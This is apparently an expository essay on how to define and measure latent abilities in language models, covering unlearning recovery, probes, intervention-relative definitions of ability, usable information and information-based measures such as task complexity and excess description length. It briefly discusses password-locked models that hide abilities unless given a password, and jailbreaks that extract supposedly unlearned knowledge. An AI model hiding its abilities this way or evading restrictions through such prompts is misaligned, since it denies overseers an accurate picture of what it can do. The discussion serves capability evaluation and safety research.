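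Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid this problem. They took facts that a model had supposedly unlearned, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and divided them into five parts. They retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the retraining couldn't teach the answers to the test. For facts from the model's first training, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an identically retrained model that had never unlearned anything. They ran the same procedure on invented birthdays that a model had never seen, and that model got no more than 31.2% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

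Researchers can also look for an ability without asking the model for an answer, by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), researchers trained models on random labels until the models could no longer do a task, yet probes could still read off the correct labels about as well as before. The probe itself might have learned the task from its training examples, but a comparison in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) helps address this objection. Fine-tuning had made a model bad at stories with a twist, but a probe found nearly as much information about such stories as before, and clearly more than in a model that had never seen any. Retraining also brought the ability back easily, which agrees with the probe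 result.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed case in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on biographies of invented people, then only on biographies of new people, whose answers resembled those of one group of the old biographies. The model's recall of the other group collapsed. As this training continued, the lost facts partly returned, although none of them appeared in the training data again. Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. When they subtracted this shift, the collapse disappeared. Training on new biographies and subtracting a shift are very different interventions, and neither supplied the missing facts.

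In their simplified mathematical model, the shift pushed every answer towards the half of the vocabulary that contained the new answers, but it left the differences between the old facts mostly intact. When recall was lowest, most of the lost facts still had the correct answer ranked first within their own half. Smaller changes specific to each fact later built up, and recall declined again. Subtracting the shift then helped less and less, as a test of stored knowledge should when some of that knowledge is really gone.

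Evidence from retraining is ambiguous, however. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that when erased knowledge returns after training on unrelated material, the weights move back almost exactly along the path they took during erasure. It's debatable whether the erased model still had the knowledge or was only close to a set of weights that did. Subtracting a known change from the weights raises the same doubt, but using probes doesn't, because they leave the weights unchanged.

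### What disagreement would show

Estimates of latent ability sometimes differ depending on whether a model is trained on rewards or demonstrations. Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters and reached 91% on GSM8K with rewards but only 83% with demonstrations. In Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics experiment, training on demonstrations succeeded, while training on rewards did badly.

A defender of the fixed-property view can attribute both results to the training methods. Reward training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one, and the locked model rarely did. Training on demonstrations makes the model fit every token, including details that don't matter for the solution, and Morris and colleagues suggest that 13 numbers are too few to store all of this. If these explanations are right, reward training should work when the model starts with better answers,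 as it did in Greenblatt and colleagues' other tasks, and training on demonstrations should work with more parameters. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, it worked best with at least a million.

A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If one method brings out an ability without supplying it, the model had the ability, even if ten other methods failed to bring it out. Deeb and Roger note that probes missed knowledge in some unlearned models, though users could still extract it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Their own method, retraining, sometimes failed too. When a model had learned invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, retraining recovered less than 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Unlearning may have removed the birthdays or hidden each one separately, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that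 their test can't guarantee removal. On the fixed-property view, there is a fact about whether the model still contains the birthdays, but failed attempts to recover them can't establish it, however many there are.

A case in which the methods rank models differently would be harder to explain. Suppose one model does better than another after any number of demonstrations, but the second does better after any amount of reward training. Two thermometers can use different scales, but they should agree on which of two baths is warmer. The defender could answer that the methods measure two abilities, perhaps the ability to follow a good approach and the ability to find one. That may well be true in a particular case. But if every reversal requires another ability, the abilities soon become hard to tell apart from the interventions that bring them out. The weights then have a separate response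 to each intervention instead of one ability that all the interventions measure.

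## The view that ability exists only relative to a class of interventions

If a model with frozen weights performs differently with each kind of help, a tester can define its ability by those performances instead of looking for a single ability behind them. On this view, "Can this model do long division?" is incomplete, like "Is Lyon far?", because it doesn't specify what help the model may get.

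An intervention class is a stated set of permitted kinds of help, such as all prompts up to a given length. A budget is the most that the help may cost in examples, attempts or computation. A checkpoint has an ability for a task, relative to a class and a budget, if at least one permitted intervention within the budget brings its performance up to a stated level. In symbols, the checkpoint M has the ability if and only if

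S(M, i) ≥ s for some i in C with cost(i) ≤ b

where C is the class, b is the budget, s is the stated level, and S(M, i) is the score M gets on the task with the help i.

The table gives an invented model's best scores on a set of algebra problems. Each row also permits everything in the rows above it.

| Permitted help | Budget | Best score | Able at a level of 60%? | Able at a level of 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
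| Plain prompts | 100 words | 35% | No | No |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 8 examples | 65% | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | 500 demonstrations | 85% | Yes | Yes |

If the tester requires 60%, the model lacks the ability relative to plain prompts but has it relative to worked examples. The two verdicts don't conflict, because they are relative to different classes of interventions on the same checkpoint. Widening the class of interventions can add abilities but never remove them, since the wider class still contains all the help that worked before. Fine-tuning produces a second set of weights, but under this definition the result is still a fact about the original checkpoint, namely that 500 demonstrations are enough to turn it into a model that scores 85%.

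A latent ability is then one that a model has relative to some wider class of interventions but lacks relative to the class used in ordinary tests. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models lack the ability to write good code relative to prompts without the password, but have it relative to prompts with the password or to fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. A model that can be unlocked by fine-tuning on one demonstration but not by any prompt is no longer a hard case, since it has the ability relative to fine-tuning but not relative to prompts.

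The definition still allows false negatives. To prove that a model lacks an ability relative to a class, a tester must show that all the permitted help fails. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to test. The 35% in the table is only the best score anyone has found, and a better prompt might exist. So even on this view, a model can have an ability that nobody has observed.

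### Lewis on the meaning of "can"

The philosophical basis for this view is David Lewis's argument about the word "can" in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). Lewis imagines a man called Tim who goes back to 1921 to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, a clear view and plenty of practice, so he can kill his grandfather. But his grandfather died in bed in 1957 and nobody can change the past, so Tim can't kill him. Lewis accepts both conclusions. He argues that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts count. Tim's success is compatible with the facts about his rifle and his aim, but not with the facts about his grandfather's later life.

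Lewis's other example is closer to the testing of models. He says that an ape can't speak Finnish but he can, because his larynx and nervous system would allow it. But he advises against taking him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he has never learned the language. He can speak Finnish relative to the facts about his anatomy, but not relative to a larger set of facts that includes his lack of training.

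When a tester permits an intervention, they stop holding some fact fixed. A tester who allows only prompting holds the weights fixed but lets the wording vary, and one who allows fine-tuning lets the weights vary too. The more facts the tester holds fixed, the less the model can do. If the tester fixes the weights, the exact prompt and the random seed, the model can do only what it actually does. Lewis accuses fatalists of a similar move, in which they treat facts about the future as if they were relevant facts about the past and conclude that nobody can do anything except what they will in fact do. A tester who concludes from one failed prompt that the model can't do a task makes a milder version of this mistake.

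Lewis allows a speaker to choose either the smaller or the larger set of facts, but not to switch between them within one argument. Similarly, two laboratories that publish opposite verdicts on a model may both be right, as long as each names one intervention class and keeps to it.

Garrett (2026) argues in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”* that mere compatibility is too weak to establish ability. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, and even with having an ape's larynx. It is also compatible with Trump's being president, but it would be absurd to conclude that anyone can speak Finnish relative to that fact. The definition for models is stricter because it requires help that would in fact raise the score to the stated level, not just that such a rise be logically possible.

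Garrett also recounts an objection by the philosopher James Van Cleve about a man threatened by a crocodile. If Lewis is right, the man can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others, and there is no further answer to whether he can escape. A company deciding whether to release a model could make the same complaint. But the man's situation determines which facts matter, such as how far he is from the crocodile and how fast he runs. A release also determines much of the intervention class, since the company knows whether users will be able to change the weights or only write prompts.

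Lewis left notes with a different account, which Garrett summarises. Someone is able to do something if there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action and would still prevent it if circumstances were slightly different. An awkwardly worded prompt is not an obstacle in this sense, because a small change of wording removes it, but missing knowledge may well be one. Someone still has to decide which changes are slight, which amounts to choosing a class of interventions.

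### Harding and Sharadin's conditions

Philosophers have also applied this work to models directly. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin with a definition that they think machine learning researchers already use. On this definition, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. These include the prompt, the way tokens are drawn from the model's probabilities, and any other software around the model. This definition has the same form as the relative one, with a very wide class of interventions and no budget.

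Harding and Sharadin reject this view because a model can succeed by coincidence. They compare such a model to Kevin, who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries only because he has seen all these vases before and memorised the labels. He can recognise vases but can't detect forgeries. In another example, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

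They therefore add a condition. A model has an ability if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call this "trying", without claiming that the model has intentions, and propose a test for it. The answer should change if the user changes 23 to 24, but not if the user writes "plus" instead of "+". The tester discards answers that fail this test and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

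These conditions only partly fix the intervention class. They exclude fine-tuning, because Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and architecture, so a fine-tuned model is a new one. The two accept success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original model. The test for trying also excludes prompts that give away the answer, but it allows prompts that teach a method. A model that learned, like the boy, to compare shapes along rows and columns would pass, because its answers would change with the shapes and not with irrelevant wording. The conditions don't limit how long or informative a prompt may be.

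Harding and Sharadin leave more of the choice of background conditions to the tester when the question is what a model can do in a particular setting. For a chatbot on a website, they expect only the prompt to vary, because the developer controls everything else. They imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model behind the filter keeps its general ability to produce such text but lacks the ability as deployed, because the filter is a fixed background condition only when the tester is judging the deployed model.

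They also want a model's ability to stay the same when the tester switches prompts. The relative definition can meet this demand, because whether some permitted prompt works doesn't depend on which prompts the tester tries. Once the class, the budget and the level are fixed, the answer depends only on the weights, so the relative view is closer to the fixed-property view than it first appears.

Harding and Sharadin consider a hard case in which developers train a model so thoroughly that it would never attempt hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems to have lost the ability. They suggest requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by how probable the action is. Availability is then a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold, which works something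 like a budget.

### Accessible support

A threshold is necessary because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in principle it could write a correct proof of any theorem by luck. A program that picked every token at random could do the same, as Harding and Sharadin point out, and nobody would credit that program with mathematical ability.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) considers only the behaviours a model can practically produce, which it calls the model's accessible support. This set depends on the base model, the decoding policy (the rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities), the evaluation signal (the means of recognising a good answer) and the compute budget.

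The number of attempts allowed can by itself change whether a model counts as able to solve a problem, even though its weights stay the same. Researchers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. For a problem that a model solves in 1% of its attempts, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is about 63%, and pass@300 is about 95%.

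The evaluation signal matters because a correct answer among 300 is useful only to someone who can identify it. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare each answer with a key. If the task were to write a moving poem, a person might have to read all 300 attempts to find one that succeeds.

Li and Liu use accessible support to separate elicitation from creation. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within the support more reliable, and creates one if it extends the support. They connect this distinction to a formula for how training reweights a base model's outputs, and distinguish four regimes of training. Since the support depends on the budget, so does the classification. Training that makes the 1% problem easy would count as creation for a tester who allows one attempt, and as elicitation for a tester who allows 300. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support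 is a diagnostic concept and that there is no single way to estimate it. Behaviour outside it is out of reach only for the present model, budget and training process, not "impossible forever".

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) adds explicit thresholds for the probability that a model solves a problem. Problems with a probability of practically zero are impossible for the model, and those above a chosen level, δ, belong to its reliable capability. The 1% problem falls in between, where results vary from one attempt to the next. Researchers can set δ anywhere above 0 and up to 1, so it serves as the stated level in the relative definition.

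### Capability under set prerequisites

An intervention class can also permit only one precisely specified kind of help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) uses such classes to find out why multimodal models, which take in pictures and video as well as text, fail at tasks with several steps. When a model puts pictures from several viewpoints in the wrong order, the error could mean that it can't reason about time, or only that it misjudged where the camera was.

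Hu and colleagues divided ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which of these depend on which. For each step, they measured

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

which is the probability that the model gets step X right when the experimenters put all of its prerequisites, A, in state a. The "do" means that they set the state themselves by writing answers into the prompt. In the natural state they write nothing, and the model has to work out the earlier steps alone. They can also supply the correct answers to the earlier steps, or incorrect ones. They call the three results natural, intrinsic and resilience capability.

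Across 12 leading models, natural capability was 0.41 on reasoning tasks, the lowest of the four task categories. With correct prerequisites, it rose to 0.72, so more than half of the errors had come from earlier steps. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72–75% of errors remained even with correct prerequisites. A tester who looked only at unaided scores would have concluded that these models were weakest at reasoning, although much of the trouble came from errors in perception.

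Models did not always gain most from help with their weakest step. In one example, supplying the answer to a single step raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, although the model was least accurate on a different step. On average, supplying the single most important prerequisite produced 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. Supplying wrong answers lowered every model's results in perception and spatial tasks but improved the results of 10 of the 12 models in reasoning tasks, perhaps because a wrong intermediate answer still gives some guidance about which steps to take.

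Both 0.72 and 0.41 are scores under conditions that the experimenters set, although the word "intrinsic" suggests that only 0.72 measures the models themselves. The 0.72 also depends on how the experimenters divided the tasks. If they had split a step in two and supplied the answer to the first half, the second half would probably have been easier than the whole step. The results show how much the models can do given particular earlier answers, which is an ability relative to an unusually well-defined class of interventions.

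### Usable information

The third technical form concerns who is reading the information, while the other two concern help and budgets. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted messages in code. An encrypted message is nearly worthless to anyone without unlimited computing power. But in Claude Shannon's information theory, it contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it.

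Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of prediction methods that an observer is allowed to use. Let f[x](y) be the probability that a method f gives to the true answer y after receiving the input x. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise that any permitted method achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

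Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty due to the input, where ∅ stands for no input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If an order is equally likely to be "attack" or "retreat", an observer without the message has one bit of uncertainty. The plain text removes that uncertainty, so it contains one bit of usable information. The encrypted text contains one bit if some method in V can break the code, and about zero bits otherwise. When V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon information.

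This view removes one difficulty with Deeb and Roger's definition, which counts a fact as present even in reversibly scrambled weights. After scrambling, the fact is no longer usable relative to methods that finish in a reasonable time. Decoding can make it usable again, so computation alone can create usable information, though it can't create Shannon information. A probe's result is also relative. If a simple probe can't read a fact from a model's internal activity but a more powerful one can, the fact is usable only for the more powerful family of probes.

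Widening the class of interventions could never lower a score in the algebra table, but widening the predictive family can lower usable information as well as raise it. Usable information is the uncertainty without the input minus the uncertainty with it, and a wider family can reduce either.

### Comparing two models

If every ability is relative to a class, it is unclear what it means for one model to be better than another. Suppose a second invented model scores 50% on the algebra problems with plain prompts, 60% with worked examples and 80% after fine-tuning. It beats the first model by 15 points in the first row of the table and loses by 5 points in each of the others. On the relative view, there is no fact about which model has more of the ability, whereas on the fixed-property view there should be one, unless the rows measure different abilities.

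But people accept this kind of answer elsewhere. If one runner wins over 100 metres and another wins the marathon, people don't insist that one of them must be faster regardless of distance. Likewise, the two models can be compared within each class of interventions. A comparison can sometimes hold across all the classes too. A third model with scores of 30%, 55% and 70% would do worse than the first model in every class, so a tester could rank it lower without choosing a class.

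A tester can use different prompts to compare two models within a class of interventions. Harding and Sharadin argue that a prompt can hold one model back more than another, so a fair tester looks for the conditions in which each model does best. The comparison then depends on how hard the tester looks. A model that got 1,000 trial prompts has an advantage over one that got ten, so the tester also has to search equally hard for both.

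Relative measures can share a unit. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) estimates in bits how usable a dataset is for a given family of models, using only two trained models, one that receives the inputs and one that does not. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information relative to an observer but also praises it for allowing many comparisons on a common scale.

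A change of ranking between classes may also be informative. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the four best models differed in natural capability but scored similarly once they had correct prerequisites, so their differences lay mostly in the earlier steps. A developer trying to improve the weakest of the four would learn more from both sets of scores than from a single overall ranking.

### The missing common cause

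Agreement between different kinds of help is harder to explain on the relative view. The fixed-property view explains it by a common cause in the weights, but the relative definition treats each success as a separate fact and gives no reason why the successes occur together.

A defender of the relative view can reply that the weights explain the whole pattern of successes and failures. Salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, so whether it is soluble depends on the liquid. Its structure explains both results, because it consists of charged particles that water can pull apart and oil can't. Likewise, the weights and the help together determine the probability of every answer, so the same weights account for success in some classes and failure in others. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) comes close to this view when it defines capability as a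 stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test conditions. Under that definition, a single failure doesn't count as a lack of capability, since it might be due to chance, ambiguous wording or faulty marking.

As it stands, the reply explains too little, because the weights are behind everything a model does, including a coincidence in which different kinds of help succeed for unrelated reasons. A chemist can go further than saying that salt has a structure, and can use that structure to predict what salt will do in a liquid nobody has tried. Explaining the agreement would require identifying what several kinds of help have in common inside the model, as Palit and colleagues did when they traced the loss of many facts to one shift and restored the facts by subtracting it. Where researchers have found such a cause, the two views differ mainly in terminology. Someone who holds the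 fixed-property view would call the cause the ability, while someone who holds the relative view would call it the reason the model has the ability relative to so many classes of interventions.

Ordinary usage may favour the fixed-property view. According to Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, when we say that someone can do something, we say that it is possible and take for granted, roughly, that a state of that person is sufficient to cause it. If he is right, the relative definition captures the claim about possibility but leaves out the cause in the subject. A tester could count a success only if it is due to the weights. But a worked example in the prompt also contributes, and the tester would have to decide how much it may contribute.

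## The view that ability is a price measured in bits

A tester who can't decide how much a worked example should be allowed to contribute to a success can try to measure the contribution. On the price view, the tester reports how much information someone would have to add to bring the model up to a given score, rather than whether the model has the ability. The information is measured in bits, where one bit is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one model needs 5,000 bits of help to solve 80% of a set of algebra problems and another needs 5 million, the first is much closer to having the ability.

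Bits also put different kinds of help on one scale. A computer can store a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights as a file, and each file has a length in bits. The relative view has no way to compare 100 words of prompt with 500 demonstrations, so a tester has to list prompts and fine-tuning separately.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The proposal grew out of a dispute about what later training does to a base model. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues showed that 1,000 examples were enough to make a base model follow instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, its first training run, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Other researchers supported the hypothesis with experiments that changed only a few weights,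 or that changed none and used a good prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) objected that scores on many tasks keep rising long after the first few examples.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute arose because neither side had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". The evidence from examples, weights and prompts also seemed to have little in common. They propose to measure all of it by the length of a computer program.

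### Task complexity

The complexity of a task at a given score is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. The program has to contain everything it uses apart from the question itself. If it may also use a model's weights at no cost, the length is the conditional complexity:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T with access to the weights θ

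Without access to the weights, the length is C(T_δ). The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is how much information the weights contain about the task.

Suppose the task is to solve 90% of a collection of school mathematics problems. A program without a model would need instructions for understanding English, planning a solution and doing the arithmetic, so even the shortest such program is presumably very long. A program with a model might only have to load the weights and add a suitable prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

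The table shows how Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn three kinds of help into programs. An adapter is a small set of trained numbers that the program adds to a model without changing its original weights.

| Kind of help | What the program stores | What happens when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The compressed text of the prompt | The computer restores the text and puts it before every question |
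| Training data | Compressed examples | The computer restores a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and repeats this until the data run out |
| Adapter | The trained numbers, in most cases at 16 bits each | The computer adds the numbers to the model |

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress text with the model itself. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Text that the model could almost have predicted therefore takes few bits, while a grammar book for a language missing from its training data would take many. The same prompt can also take more bits with one model than with another.

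### What a few thousand bits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three models with public weights and training data: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were GSM8K mathematics problems, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, a set of requests with rules a program can check, such as using only lowercase letters. In the main experiments, they used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of training.

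Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The program is 545 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph of plain text. The script that runs a model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement required only about 1,400 more. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a person.

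Raising Olmo3-32B's mathematics score by another six points, to 78.4%, required a program about 275 times as long. That program was about 1.2 million bits, the size of one photograph from a standard image collection, and even the largest programs hardly raised the score further. The shortest useful programs mostly stored prompts, those of medium length stored training examples, and the longest stored adapters.

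This steep rise explains how both sides of the dispute could have good evidence. A little help can produce most of the gain, as Zhou and colleagues found, and scores can keep rising with more data, as their critics found. Whether the help counts as small depends on the target score.

Measuring ability in bits also changes how some earlier results can be interpreted. In 2024, Liu, Xiao and colleagues showed that they could compress the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight is 3 billion bits, but the whole mathematics training set takes up only about 30 million. A program that stores the examples and repeats the training is therefore a hundred times shorter. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, argued in 2025 that reasoning is not superficial, because they couldn't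 produce it by training only a model's last layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that this method gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so its failure is little evidence of how many bits reasoning requires.

### How training changes the price

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared checkpoints from different stages of training to see when the number of bits needed for a given score falls. On the mathematics problems, the best score they reached with Olmo3-7B was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights, but the higher score took about 5 million bits. After post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, program length made little difference beyond about 10,000 bits. On the IFEval requests, the best score took 25 million bits before post-training, and afterwards length again made little difference beyond 10,000 bits.

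So pretraining made good scores possible with these methods, and post-training cut the number of bits needed to reach them by a factor of hundreds or thousands. However, the post-training data of both model families included training data for the mathematics problems and the IFEval requests, and training a model on a task in advance supplies many of the bits it would otherwise need later. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop, and they repeated the comparison on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

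Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics, and none of the programs for its pretrained weights came close to the higher figure. That score still has a price from the pretrained weights, because a program can store a complete new set of weights, which takes about 48 billion bits for SmolLM3. A program that stored the post-trained weights would score 82.8% from any starting point, even random weights. On the price view, then, no model simply lacks an ability that another model has, because the price is at most the number of bits needed to store the other model.

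### Excess description length

A program's length measures how much someone has to write down, but not how much of it the model learns from. Donoway, Joren and colleagues' excess description length addresses this by measuring what fine-tuning adds. It is based on the model's loss on an example, which is −log₂ p when the model gives the correct answer probability p. The loss is 2 bits at a probability of 25% and about 0.1 bits at 93%.

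Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob. They have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She has fine-tuned her copy and wants Bob to end up with the same weights. Sending him the weights might take billions of bits, so she sends him the answers one at a time, encoded with the model. Each answer costs as many bits as the model's current loss on it. After each one, both of them train a copy on that answer in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical and the improved model can encode the next answer. For n examples, Alice sends

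ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ)

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its answer, θᵢ₋₁ is the model before it trains on that example, and ℓ is the loss. Bob can then go over the same answers as often as he likes at no further cost.

Some of these bits don't help with new questions. Even the finished model, θ*, is a little uncertain about them, with an average test loss of L(θ*), so it would need n × L(θ*) bits to encode n new answers. Donoway and colleagues subtract this amount and keep the rest, which is the excess description length:

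EDL = the sum over all n examples of [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L(θ*)]

Each example contributes its loss just before the model trains on it, minus the final test loss. The total is the area between the loss curve for the first pass through the data and the final test loss.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples. Both start with a loss of 2.0 bits and finish with a test loss of 0.1, so tests before and after training give the same results for both. One model's loss reaches 0.1 after a single example, while the other's falls in a straight line over all 100.

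| | Improves after one example | Improves steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first example | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Loss on the other 99 | 0.1 bits each | Falls evenly to 0.1 bits |
| Sum of the losses | 11.9 bits | 105 bits |
| 100 × final test loss | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Excess description length | 1.9 bits | 95 bits |

The gradual learner took in fifty times as much information to reach the same result. Donoway and colleagues would read the 1.9 bits as a sign of elicitation and the 95 bits as a sign of teaching.

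Memorising answers doesn't by itself raise the excess description length. If the answers are random choices among four options, each takes 2 bits to encode before the model has trained on it. The model may memorise them all, but each new answer will still take 2 bits, so the excess description length is zero.

### Telling teaching from elicitation by the trend

A single low excess description length can mislead, because a model that has learned almost nothing also has one. Donoway and colleagues therefore track how the bits per example change as the training set grows. They model teaching as a collection of separate facts, each of which has to appear in training once. Early on, most examples are about new facts and the final test loss is still high, so little remains after subtracting it. As the training set covers more of the facts, the test loss falls and each example contributes more on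 average. Once nearly all the facts have appeared, further examples add almost nothing.

The table applies their formula to an invented task with 100 facts, each of which lowers the loss on its own questions by 2 bits, and compares the result with the model that improved after one example.

| Training examples | Bits per example, one lesson needed | Bits per example, 100 facts needed |
|---|---|---|
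| 10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 179 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

With only ten examples, the model that has to learn everything absorbs less than the model that needs one lesson. The two differ in how the number of bits per example changes as examples are added. It falls from the start when one lesson is enough, but when everything has to be learned it rises first, peaking at about 1.8 examples per fact in this simplified model.

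*Bits That Count* (2026) tests the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, and in many cases only a few bits from a single example. In their theoretical paper, Donoway and colleagues preview figures from companion experiments on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the theory predicts, the bits per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. The measure dropped to nearly zero when the experimenters shuffled the labels.

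These comparisons would be partly circular if fast learning were the only reason to call a case elicitation. In one experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by first teaching a model multiplication in operator notation, such as 6 × 7, and then measuring how it learned a related task. After this preparation, learning on the related task changed from a teaching pattern to an elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. The researchers knew what the model had already learned because they had taught it themselves, much as Greenblatt and colleagues knew what their locked models could do.

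An adapter with too few trained numbers for the task does worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues report that this happens at a threshold of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained number in elicitation, but only above 1 bit in teaching. Limited storage would not explain this difference, because an adapter's storage limit should be about the same in both cases. *How much can language models memorize?* (2026) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, so the adapters in elicitation fall behind long before they could reach that limit. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the thresholds open.

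### Why the true price is unknown

Nobody can calculate task complexity in general, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only report the shortest programs they found, and shorter ones may exist. For example, a tester who doesn't know a locked model's password might unlock it with a program that fine-tunes it on a demonstration, and report that program's length, although a program containing the password might be much shorter.

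The known programs probably contain some waste. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model compresses text twice as well with an adapter for that kind of text as without one, so a compressed prompt or data set may not be as short as it could be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count 16 bits for each number in an ordinary adapter, far more than the 3.6 bits that a weight can apparently store. They tried combining stored examples with a few trained numbers but found no shorter programs. Their programs may already be close to the shortest possible, or the combination may just have been a poor one.

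An upper bound can show that an ability takes few bits, but not that it takes many. This matters for a use that Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest. Before publishing a model's weights, a company could estimate how much information they contain about a dangerous task. If they contained little, publishing them would hardly make the task easier. But that amount is the difference between the task's complexity without the model and its complexity with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no good way to estimate the first, and even with an upper bound for each, subtracting one from the other would not give a bound on the difference.

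The definition also leaves out computing time. A program that plays perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end is fairly short, though it would never finish in practice. Perfect chess is therefore a simple task even without a model, if only program length counts. Xu and colleagues' usable information avoids this problem by limiting the methods an observer may use. The problem is less serious for programs that run in a reasonable time, but even a short one can take a great deal of computation, as Wang and colleagues' training on one mathematics problem did.

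### Cheap lessons and expensive reminders

The price view would explain revealing and building simply if revealing an ability always took few bits and building one always took many. But one well-chosen example can settle a great deal. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example shows which kind of answer the user wants. In their account, elicitation works like this when the model can already respond in several ways and only needs to be shown which one applies.

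They express this as a choice among rules. Suppose a model considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a question. If the correct answer is "yes", the other 1,023 rules are eliminated. The model had given this answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, so its loss was 10 bits, even though the question had only two possible answers. Such answers are necessarily rare. Donoway and colleagues go too far when they write that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be large even if the label's own entropy, its average uncertainty, is small. Mutual information cannot exceed that entropy, so a yes-or-no answer can supply at most one bit on average.

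Their account explains why revealing an ability can take few bits, but it doesn't mean that building one must take many, because a new method can be as short as the one the boy learned for his puzzles. Revealing an ability might also take many bits. If a model responded only to a random password of 10,000 characters, and no other help worked, any program that unlocked the model would have to contain that password, even though the password would teach the model nothing.

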